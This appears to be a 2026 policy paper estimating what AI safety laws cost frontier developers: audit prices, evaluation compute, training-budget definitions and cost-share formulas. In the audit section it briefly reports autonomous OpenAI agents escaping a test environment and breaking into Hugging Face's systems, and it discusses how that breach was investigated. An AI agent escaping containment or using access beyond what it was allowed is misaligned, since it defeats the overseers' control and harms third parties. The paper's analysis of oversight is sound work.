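At the first level, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second, the auditor could report that it had repeated the company's own tests and checked that staff followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI, defined as systems no more than a year behind the best, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible, so their prices for both are guesses about services that nobody sells yet. They attach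 "very high uncertainty" to all the prices. Automation could lower the prices, though auditors may also need to spend more on computing as the risks grow.

These audits involve far more work than the one The Future Society had in mind. At the institute's rate of $3,000 a day, $300,000 to $600,000 would pay for 100 to 200 days of an expert's time, whereas the institute allowed ten days for a routine evaluation and 30 for a stringent one.

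An audit can also be much cheaper if its scope is narrow enough. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation of a breach in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. At $3,000 a day each, their time would cost $54,000. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact their report.

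Restrictions like these may also raise the price of a proper audit. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit, varying how much the auditor could see inside a model, how many queries it could make and how large an analysis program it could run. For measuring unfair treatment of two groups, queries and computing mattered more than access, so an auditor who couldn't see inside the model could compensate by spending more on them. But access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had tampered with the evidence. The first two experiments used small models built for the purpose, and the paper gives no prices, so it indicates only whether costs would rise or fall.

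Illinois has created the first legally mandated market for such work. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's act on 6 July 2026. The audit it requires doesn't match any of the four levels. It is smaller than a first-level audit because it need not involve testing, but its company-wide review of internal controls is closer to the second level. The act's text (Illinois General Assembly) allows the developer to restrict note-taking and to insist that auditors work on its premises, both of which would slow them down. A price between $300,000 and $1 million seems plausible, but no audit report is due before 2028.

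### The 2023 shares with dearer audits

The new prices can replace the external evaluation in The Future Society's calculation, with its training budget and its other two items left as they were. The institute converted currency at about $1.08 to the euro, so the calculation becomes:

cost share = (internal evaluation + documents and quality management + audit price in dollars ÷ 1.08) ÷ training budget

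For a model of 10^24 FLOP and an audit costing $1 million, this gives:

(€362,500 + €360,000 + €925,926) ÷ €60,683,754 = 2.7 percent

The table below shows the results for the other sizes and prices. In the last column, $5 million stands for "several million". The denominator of each share excludes compliance costs.

| Training compute | With the 2023 evaluation price | Audit at $300,000 | Audit at $600,000 | Audit at $1 million | Audit at $5 million |
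|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.36% | 1.65% | 2.11% | 2.72% | 8.82% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.42% | 0.48% | 0.60% | 0.75% | 2.33% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.28% |

At 10^26 FLOP, the cheapest audit lowers the share a little. The Future Society had already budgeted about $443,000 for external evaluation at that size, in the middle of the first-level range, so its forecast for the largest models has held up well. At 10^24 FLOP it budgeted only about $109,000, roughly a third of the lowest price in the newer estimate.

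A second-level audit raises the share at 10^24 FLOP from 1.4 to 2.7 percent. At 10^26 it adds less than 0.03 percentage points, and an audit would have to cost more than $20 million to bring the share to 1 percent. Repeat audits would raise the shares only slightly, to 2.9 percent at 10^24 FLOP and 0.14 percent at 10^26, if every model that failed needed a second audit at the full $1 million and models failed as often as the institute assumed.

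The price Brundage and colleagues give seems to cover only the audit, so the developer's staff time would be extra. The Future Society allowed €34,400 a month for staff time. At that rate, six months would add 0.3 percentage points at 10^24 FLOP and 0.01 at 10^26.

The 8.8 percent figure assumes continuous oversight of a model far smaller than today's best. Nobody has proposed this; advocates of continuous oversight want it for the most dangerous systems. The European and state laws described earlier do not require an audit at 10^24 FLOP either. The 2.1 and 2.7 percent figures are more useful because they show the cost a new law would impose if it extended ordinary audits down to that size.

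### Computing for evaluations

The Future Society left out the cost of running the model during tests. This omission was small in 2023 but has since grown, because newer models use more computing time by producing long chains of reasoning before they answer.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running three standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) on models available between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the market price per token. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The cost of testing the best model at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. The second trend is the relevant one for a frontier developer, though it is based on seven or fewer leading models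 per benchmark.

Evaluations still cost modest sums. One run of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, costs thousands of dollars on some models. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a case in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI. A developer should pay less than these market prices to run its own model on its own chips. But the study excluded newer tests in which a model works on a long task by itself. These tests cost more and are closer to what an evaluator needs to find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack.

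A hundred runs at $5,000 each would cost $500,000. That exceeds the institute's whole allowance for external evaluation of a 10^26 FLOP model, but is 0.02 percent of the model's training budget. For a 10^24 FLOP model, the same sum would be 0.8 percent of the training budget, although testing such a small model should cost much less.

### Official costings and company statements

Legislators passed SB 53 without an official estimate of what compliance would cost developers. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of August 2025, written when the bill still required annual audits from 2030, covers only the state's costs. The Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. The rest of the analysis covers the courts, the labour commissioner and a public computing cluster.

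The $2 million California expected to spend also helps estimate what New York and Illinois will charge companies for running their laws. If each state's office cost about the same and five companies split the bill, each company would pay $400,000 a year per state, as much as the highest estimate for writing and maintaining a safety protocol.

A more ambitious regulator could cost companies far more. In January 2026 California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot initiative to create a commission that would certify frontier AI companies every year and could delay increases in their models' capabilities. The office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Companies would pay for it through registration fees and an annual charge of up to 0.5 percent of their California revenue. A company with $10 billion in California revenue could owe up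 to $50 million, or 2.3 percent of The Future Society's budget for a model of 10^26 FLOP. The proposal is not law, but a charge tied to revenue could easily exceed all other compliance costs.

No developer appears to have published its own compliance costs, and the European Commission does not appear to have estimated the cost of following its code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies have instead described how much of the work is new. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Rinehart quotes Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE bill, as saying similarly that it would not require many changes from most companies. OpenAI went further and endorsed the Illinois act, which requires audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on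 Frontier AI Systems*. A company that endorses a law has reason to describe it as easy to follow, but a developer would be unlikely to support a duty that it expected to add noticeably to its costs.

### Which costs recur and which are new

The estimates above mix annual costs per company with costs per model, and new spending with spending that would have happened anyway. The table separates these. Its last column, a judgement about large developers in 2026, is the least certain.

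| Cost | Grows with training compute? | Falls on | How often | New because of the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports to a regulator | No | Company | Every quarter or year | Mostly |
| Safety framework or protocol | No | Company | Written once, reviewed yearly | Partly |
| Transparency report or system card | No | Each model version | Each release | Very little |
| Quality management system | No | Company | Built once, then yearly upkeep | Partly |
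| Internal evaluation staff | Slowly | Each model version | Each release | Partly |
| Computing for evaluations | Yes | Each model version | Each round of tests | Partly |
| First-level audit | Slowly | One system | Each audit | Partly |
| Second-level audit or higher | Slowly | Company | Yearly or continuous | Mostly |
| Illinois compliance audit | No | Company | Yearly | Yes |
| Charges for running the state laws | No | Company | Yearly | Yes |

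Transparency reports add very little to compliance costs because California, Illinois and New York all accept a system card instead. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms this for New York. Incident reports should be rare, so the table leaves them out. Goyal and colleagues note that even the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

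The Future Society charged the whole cost of a quality management system to a single model, although a company needs only one system for all its models. A developer that released four models of 10^24 FLOP and divided the €330,000 among them would lower each model's cost share from 1.36 to 0.95 percent. Charging a company-wide audit to one model, as in the recalculation above, likewise overstates the share for any developer with several models.

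Costs that recur with each version can raise compliance's share of the training budget, because developers update their models often and an update may need new tests without a new training run of the original size. A large developer that trains one model of 10^26 FLOP in a year would pay about $3.4 million, or 0.16 percent of the training budget. This covers the institute's internal evaluation and quality management, a second-level audit at $1 million, $500,000 of computing for tests, and $400,000 to each of two states. If the developer released ten versions of the model that year and repeated the full internal evaluation and the computing for each, the bill would exceed $14 million, or about 0.7 percent of the budget. Few updates would need such thorough tests, but at this size the number of versions affects the bill more than the choice between a first-level and a second-level audit.

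## What counts as the training budget

The choice of training budget can change the cost share far more than any uncertainty about compliance costs. At 10^25 FLOP, replacing The Future Society's external evaluation with a $1 million audit less than doubles the share. Replacing the institute's budget, which includes the full price of the chips, with a low estimate of the cost of renting chips for the same run multiplies it by 36.

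The gap is so wide because a training run uses up only a small part of its hardware's value. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, researchers at Stanford University and Epoch AI, a group that tracks computing and spending in AI, estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy. They estimated that the final training run, which produced the released model, used up less than $40 million in hardware value and electricity combined.

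### Five bases

The table below shows five ways to calculate the training budget, with GPT-4 as the example. Every row uses The Future Society's estimate of GPT-4's compliance costs, about $1.11 million. As in the rest of this section, the denominator excludes compliance costs.

| Basis | What it counts | Question it answers | GPT-4 budget | Cost share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Full price of the chips, servers and networking | How high is the barrier to a new entrant that must buy its hardware? | $800 million | 0.14% |
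| Amortised | Value the hardware loses during the final run, plus energy | What does the run cost a developer that owns its chips? | $40 million | 2.8% |
| Rental | Chip-hours in the final run at cloud prices | What does the run cost a developer that rents? | About $80 million | 1.4% |
| Development | Staff, experiments, failed attempts and the final run, with hardware amortised | How heavy is the burden on one project? | $140 million to $190 million | 0.6% to 0.8% |
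| Company | A year's spending on research, for all models | Can the company afford to comply? | About $505 million | 0.2% |

The last three budgets are rougher than the first two. The rental figure assumes that GPT-4 followed the average pattern, in which estimates based on cloud prices are about twice the amortised cost. The development figure starts from the study's estimate that OpenAI used up $90 million of hardware over GPT-4's whole development. Hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of development costs for the models the study examined, which implies a total of $140 million to $190 million. The company figure adds the $89 million OpenAI reportedly spent on staff in 2022 to its $416 million for computing and data, so it includes some of the cost of running products.

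The share varies twentyfold across the table, although GPT-4 and its compliance cost stay the same. The development basis is the fairest for judging the burden on one project because it includes the salaries of the people who build the model, and the compliance cost is also largely salaries. Dividing by the cost of chips alone makes the burden look heavier than it is. For the company basis, the numerator should instead be a year of compliance costs for all of the company's models.

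### How Epoch AI estimated the costs

To amortise the hardware, the researchers assumed that chips lose value because better ones keep arriving. On past trends a chip is worth about 72 percent of its price after one year, and about half after two. For a run of a few months, the formula is approximately:

amortised hardware cost ≈ value of the hardware at the start × length of the run in years × 0.32

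A 90-day run on new hardware therefore uses up about 8 percent of the purchase price, and a 30-day run less than 3 percent. The researchers then added electricity, estimated from the chips' power consumption, running time and cooling overhead. On average, chips made up 44 percent of the amortised cost of a final run, other server parts 29 percent, networking between servers 17 percent and energy 9 percent.

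By this breakdown, chips are only about half of the hardware cost, while The Future Society assumed 70 percent. Correcting that share alone would raise its estimate of GPT-4's hardware budget from about $446 million to almost $640 million, which explains more than half of the gap with Epoch AI's estimate of $800 million.

The formula counts the cost of the chips only for the hours in which a model uses them. This suits a company that keeps its cluster busy with other work. If a start-up bought a cluster for one model and then left it idle, the cost of that model would be much closer to the cluster's purchase price.

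The study estimated the full development cost of four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3), GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The researchers assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final training run. They estimated staff costs from each model's list of contributors, which had 284 people for GPT-4, and assumed that most of them worked on the model part-time. They used a median pay of $330,000 a year, including equity, taxes and benefits.

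In June 2024, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) attributed 47 to 67 percent of development costs to hardware, 29 to 49 percent to research staff and 2 to 6 percent to energy. The current version lowers the top of the hardware range to 64 percent and leaves the other ranges unchanged. When equity is excluded, staff make up about a fifth to a third of the total.

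Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, partly because Google makes its own chips, which lowers the hardware cost. Google also listed 941 contributors, so the method may overstate the labour. The researchers left out the costs of acquiring data and of the data centre building. Including them would enlarge the budget and reduce compliance's share of it. The researchers warned against extending the staff percentages to later models, and no comparable breakdown for a single model seems to have appeared since.

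### The 2023 bill against the cost of renting chips

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine. They put the cost of a training run at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26 FLOP.

These are rental prices. Heim and Koessler assumed $1.80 an hour for an H100, the Nvidia chip that succeeded the A100, and counted only the final large run. They excluded staff, experiments and any training after the main stage, known as pre-training. With The Future Society's compliance bill converted at the institute's rate of $1.08 to the euro, the cost share at 10^25 FLOP is:

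$1.06 million ÷ $7 million = 15 percent

At 10^26 FLOP, the institute's compliance estimate is $1.53 million, or 2.2 percent of the training cost. Heim and Koessler gave no price for a 10^24 FLOP training run, but scaling their price down in proportion gives $0.7 million. The institute's compliance estimate for a run that size is $0.89 million, so complying would cost more than the training.

The $7 million figure is probably too low. Heim and Koessler call their rental price "rather optimistic", and the total requires each chip to average 72 percent of its peak speed in the usual 16-bit number format. Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15 to 35 percent for pre-training on a similar chip, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. At 25 percent and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $22 million and the share falls to 4.7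 percent. That budget fits the European Commission's estimate of tens of millions of euros.

Including staff costs in the training budget lowers the compliance share again, by an amount that depends on how team size varies with model size. The Future Society assumed staff costs of €41.4 million ($44.7 million) for every model size. Adding that to Heim and Koessler's rental prices makes the share about 2 percent at both 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and 1.3 percent at 10^26. The share falls much less steeply with model size than in the 2023 estimate, because staff costs make up most of the smaller budgets.

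One could instead assume, based on Epoch AI's percentages, that staff costs grow in proportion to computing. If development takes 2.2 times the computing of the final run, which is near the middle of the researchers' range, and staff account for 40 percent of the total, a model of 10^25 FLOP costs about $26 million to develop. The compliance share is then 4.1 percent. Across the full ranges for computing and staff, it runs from 1.9 to 9 percent.

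| Training budget | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase basis with constant staff (The Future Society) | 1.4% | 0.42% | 0.07% |
| Amortised basis, scaled from GPT-4 | 48% | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| Rent for the final run (Heim and Koessler) | 127% | 15% | 2.2% |
| Rent at $2 an hour and 25 percent of peak speed | 40% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Heim and Koessler's rent plus constant staff | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
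| Heim and Koessler's rent plus experiments and proportional staff | 35% | 4.1% | 0.6% |

The amortised row scales Epoch AI's $40 million figure for GPT-4 in proportion to compute. Compliance costs are a smaller share of the training budget in this row than at Heim and Koessler's rental prices, even though renting normally costs more than owning. This is because GPT-4 ran on older chips that delivered less compute per dollar, and Heim and Koessler assumed an unusually efficient run.

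At 10^26 FLOP, compliance costs at most 2.2 percent of the training budget however the budget is defined, so the claim that compliance is cheap holds. At 10^25 FLOP, the claim needs a qualification, because a cost of 4 or 5 percent is noticeable even if it is unlikely to stop a project.

At 10^24 FLOP, compliance costs as a share of the training budget depend almost entirely on what is assumed about staff. Neither staffing assumption is realistic at that size. Half of OpenAI's 2022 workforce is too many people, and proportional scaling leaves about $1 million, enough for three of the researchers in Epoch AI's estimate. With a team costing €10 million, the share would be 7.7 percent. A company that small would also be unlikely to add five full-time evaluators for three months, as The Future Society assumed, so its compliance costs might be lower.

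### Experiments and final runs

Newer evidence suggests that the final run is a smaller part of research computing than the 2024 study implied. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs of released models. The rest paid for smaller experiments, artificially generated training data, basic research and unreleased models.

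The $5 billion comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last months of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts 2024 research spending at $2 billion.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs by adding up estimates for each model. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Mid-range values give a cost of $400 million or more, so GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the total.

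Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The table below gives their results and Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic, which comes from press reports of the company's projections. The last column divides The Future Society's compliance cost figure for one model of 10^25 FLOP by the year's spending on research computing.

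| Company | Period | Research computing | Part spent on final runs | Cost share of one model's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 0.02% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | No estimate | 0.03% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 0.8% |

By these estimates, research computing costs 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs, compared with 1.2 to 4 times in the 2024 study. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because a company's yearly total includes basic research and abandoned projects that the 2024 method would not have charged to a particular model. The newer figures also measure money rather than operations. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, so the gap between research and final runs is narrower in operations than in spending.

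If a developer's total research spending is ten times the cost of the final run, the total for Heim and Koessler's $7 million run at 10^25 FLOP is $70 million. Compliance costs then fall from 15 to 1.5 percent of the budget, even before staff costs are added to it.

A company that copies the leaders may not benefit from this larger denominator. Denain and Wu point out that a follower can learn which methods work from publications, rumours or the leaders' own models, and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax's higher percentage fits that explanation, although it falls to about 12 percent without the company's Hailuo video models. Z.ai's percentage does not fit. Three companies are too few to show whether followers spend less on experiments, but if they do, the same compliance bill takes a larger share of their budgets than of the leaders'.

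### What companies spend in a year

Research spending at the largest developers now exceeds any plausible compliance cost. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), a report on the company's filing for its stock market listing. The trade magazine R&D World put Anthropic's research and development spending in the same six months at $9.74 billion.

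The research figure must include some of the computing, so adding the two amounts would count that part twice. They total $18.7 billion, but the filing reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, which implies total operating costs of only about $17 billion.

By earlier estimates, a large developer would spend about $3.4 million a year on compliance with one model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and about $14 million if it fully tested ten versions. Anthropic's research spending would reach $19.5 billion if it continued at the same rate all year. Even the higher compliance estimate is less than 0.1 percent of that.

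Final training runs also look small compared with these totals. At $2 per chip-hour and 25 percent of peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $225 million, or 2.3 percent of what Anthropic spent on research in half a year. The actual cost may be higher, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. These sums include the cost of serving customers, so they are too large to use as training budgets.

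A company that spends heavily can't necessarily afford to spend more. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax had revenue of $53 million and expenses of $314 million in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai had revenue of $27 million and expenses of $312 million in six months. Both depended on investors' money, and compliance costs use up some of that money even if they are a small share of the research budget. The state laws avoid this problem by using a revenue test instead of a spending test.

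Outsiders may soon get better figures for this comparison. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track how leading developers allocate their computing. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor such measurements.

### Buying chips or renting them

The Future Society saw GPT-4 as an asset on which a company could build many products, so it compared compliance costs with the investment needed to create that asset. It also argued that capital was the bottleneck, since developers often had to buy their own chips.

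That describes a new entrant reasonably well if it has to buy a cluster before it can train anything, but it describes the leading developers poorly. OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI computing hardware in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic still rent most of theirs. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax did all its research on rented chips.

Companies also reuse chips, sometimes for a competitor's models. xAI built its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and has since agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second xAI site. Charging the whole purchase price of Colossus 1 to one model would ignore its later use by xAI and Anthropic.

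The institute ignored the remaining value of both the hardware and the compliance work, but the hardware keeps much more of its value. New hardware is still worth about 92 percent of its original price after a 90-day run. A quality management system is also reusable, but testing one particular model makes up more than half of the institute's compliance total at 10^24 FLOP and about three quarters at 10^26. A developer can't sell that testing or use much of it for the next model.

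Companies that rent chips still need capital. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion. A company that has to sign such contracts faces a financial barrier much like that of a company that buys its chips. The institute was therefore right that the price of a few weeks' chip time understates what it takes to compete at the frontier, but it was wrong to use the cost of entering the industry to measure the burden on a single model.

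### Rules for counting cost and compute

Developers can make a model look cheap by leaving some costs out of its reported budget. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to train it. If $6 million were the whole budget, The Future Society's lowest figure for compliance costs would be 15 percent of it.

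Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for laws that use cost or compute thresholds. The broadest is to count all of a developer's technical spending on a project, including what it spends on preparing data, "teacher" models such as R1, and versions it trained and then discarded. They would exempt models and datasets that others have released openly, because anyone can use those for free. A developer's own recent releases would still count, because otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and restart the count from zero.

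They would also exempt work that serves only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers or training a model to refuse criminal requests. Without this exemption, more thorough testing could push a developer's model over the threshold. Applied to the cost share, the same rule would keep most testing costs out of the training budget. The rule would be hard to apply because the same training can make a model both safer and more useful. The developer would have to justify each exemption in a form an auditor could check.

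Under the remaining principles, developers could use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, but would have to file itemised reports. Regulators would update the rules regularly and set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and crossing either would trigger the duties. With only one threshold, a developer could stay under it by switching between human-written data, which is expensive but needs no computing, and machine-generated data, which is cheap but needs computing.

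The Frontier Model Forum, a group formed by large AI companies, recommends a narrower count that includes only end-to-end training and leaves out discarded versions and repeated calculations. Casper and colleagues regard these exclusions as loopholes, and the amount of computing excluded can be large. If development took four times the computing of the final run, the top of Epoch AI's range, a model with a final run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP would reach 10^26 under the broad rule but stay well below it under the narrow one.

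Heim and Koessler also prefer a narrow count that includes only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to it, and at most 14 percent in all but one of the cases they knew of. Measuring and reporting again after every small update would itself raise compliance costs. A recital in the AI Act, by contrast, includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data in the total.

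A narrow count helps a developer by keeping models under the threshold and making the duties look expensive compared with the training budget. The broad count reduces both advantages but still omits part of the budget, because Casper and colleagues exclude labour and hardware purchases from their definition of development. Casper and colleagues' rules would give a cost share of 4 to 13 percent at 10^25 FLOP, based on Heim and Koessler's prices and Epoch AI's range for experiments. To know the burden on a project, a regulator would also have to ask for staff costs.

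## How the cost share changes with model size and over time

Compliance takes up a smaller share of the training budget as models grow. For a developer that keeps training models of the same size, the share rises each year because computing gets cheaper. At the frontier, the share falls as long as companies keep spending more on each training run.

### A formula for the share

Four quantities determine the share:

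cost share = K / (L + pC)

K is the compliance cost for one model, which The Future Society estimated at about $1.06 million for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. L is the cost of the staff who build the model. C is the training compute and p is the price of one operation, so pC is the computing cost of the final training run. Because one operation costs so little, it is easier to quote the price per 10^25 operations.

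The price of 10^25 FLOP was $7 million at Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental rate, and about $22.5 million at $2 per chip-hour with chips running at a quarter of their peak speed. O'Keefe and Frazier's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* gives a figure between the two, roughly $100 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2023, or $10 million per 10^25 FLOP.

When staff cost much more than computing, the share is close to K / L and hardly depends on the size of the model. When computing costs much more than staff, a tenfold larger run cuts the share to about a tenth. With a $10 million team and a price of $22.5 million per 10^25 FLOP, staff and computing cost the same at about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so most of the decline happens above that size.

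The compliance cost K is not completely fixed. The Future Society assumed that larger models need longer testing, which raises its estimate to $1.53 million at 10^26 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's price and with no staff costs, the share therefore falls by a factor of seven, rather than ten, between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. It would stop falling only if compliance costs grew as fast as the training budget.

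Testing costs could grow faster than the institute assumed. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models on a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so an evaluator who keeps the budget fixed may underestimate what a model can do. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a 30-million-token attempt costs $300, and a thousand cost $300,000. That would add more than a quarter to K at 10^25 FLOP, but it is small compared with a frontier model's training budget.

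### The size at which compliance becomes cheap

Rearranging the formula gives the training compute at which compliance takes up a chosen share, s, of the budget:

C = (K / s − L) / p

With K at $1.06 million, no staff costs and a price of $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, the 5 percent point is:

($1.06 million ÷ 0.05) ÷ $7 million × 10^25 = 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The 1 percent point is five times higher, at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table below gives both points for other prices and staff costs, with K held at $1.06 million.

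| Price of 10^25 FLOP | Staff cost | Share reaches 5% at | Share reaches 1% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million | None | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $7 million | $10 million | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $7 million | $44.7 million | Never | 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $10 million | None | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $22.5 million | None | 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
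| $22.5 million | $10 million | 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

In the third row, which uses The Future Society's staff cost, compliance would come to 2.4 percent of the budget even if computing were free, so the share can't reach 5 percent at any model size.

If K grows as the institute assumed, both points in the first row rise to about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP for 5 percent and 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP for 1 percent.

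Neither percentage marks a natural limit. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on work related to regulation. (The Future Society's figure for 10^24 FLOP is the same by coincidence.) Labour is only part of a firm's spending, so a developer whose compliance costs reached 1 percent of its whole budget would probably be spending a larger share of its budget on compliance than the average firm.

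### Cheaper computing at a fixed threshold

Epoch AI estimates that the inflation-adjusted performance per dollar of newly bought AI chips rose by about 49 percent a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. If rental prices fall accordingly, a given amount of computing costs about a third less each year.

The next table applies that trend to a model of 10^25 FLOP, starting from $22.5 million in 2026. Compliance costs stay at $1.06 million.

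| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing bill | $22.5 million | $15.1 million | $10.1 million | $6.8 million |
| Cost share, computing only | 4.7% | 7.0% | 10.5% | 15.6% |
| Cost share with a $10 million team | 3.3% | 4.2% | 5.3% | 6.3% |

After three years, the compliance cost has more than tripled as a share of the computing bill, although neither the law nor the cost itself has changed. The 2029 figure would be 12 percent at one end of Epoch AI's interval and 22 percent at the other. Staff costs slow the rise because salaries don't fall with the price of chips.

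The price per operation may fall faster than this under the state laws, which count every operation equally. Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations, which give more weight to calculations with longer numbers. Older AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches to 8-bit numbers reaches the threshold for about half the money.

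A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2029 will also be more capable than one trained with the same compute today. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (CNAS, 2024) estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight to nine months. If models trained with 10^25 FLOP become capable enough to need the tests that only frontier models need today, K will rise while the training budget shrinks.

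The effect would be stronger under a law that set its threshold by capability instead of compute. CNAS estimated that better chips and algorithms together reduce the cost of a given capability by a factor of 1,000 over five years, or about fourfold a year. At that rate, the computing cost would fall more than 60-fold in three years, and a fixed compliance cost could soon exceed it.

### Growing budgets at the frontier

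Frontier developers have used cheaper chips to train larger models instead of saving money. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, the training compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. If each operation gets a third cheaper each year, the computing bill still grows about 3.4-fold.

On that trend, a 10^26 FLOP run that costs $225 million in 2026 would have a successor costing about $8.5 billion in 2029. If K stayed at $1.53 million, the cost share would fall from 0.7 percent to about 0.02 percent. Even if compliance costs tripled, the share would be 0.05 percent.

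Earlier growth was slower. In March 2024 CNAS reported that the training costs of the largest models were doubling about every ten months, or growing 2.3-fold a year. At that rate the 2029 run would cost $2.7 billion, and the share would be 0.06 percent.

Fivefold growth can't continue for long, because the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Leading developers have managed it partly by taking a larger part of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably still use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so they have some room to take more. Once they use most of it, their computing can grow only about as fast as chip production, and the frontier share would fall more slowly.

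### Anthropic's disclosure

Few developers publish their models' training compute, so outsiders often infer it from what a model can do. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). At $22.5 million per 10^25 FLOP, a training run of that size would cost about $2.25 billion.

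Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, often much less. The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by the company's chief science officer on how to measure progress. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate how much computing the company's models need, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

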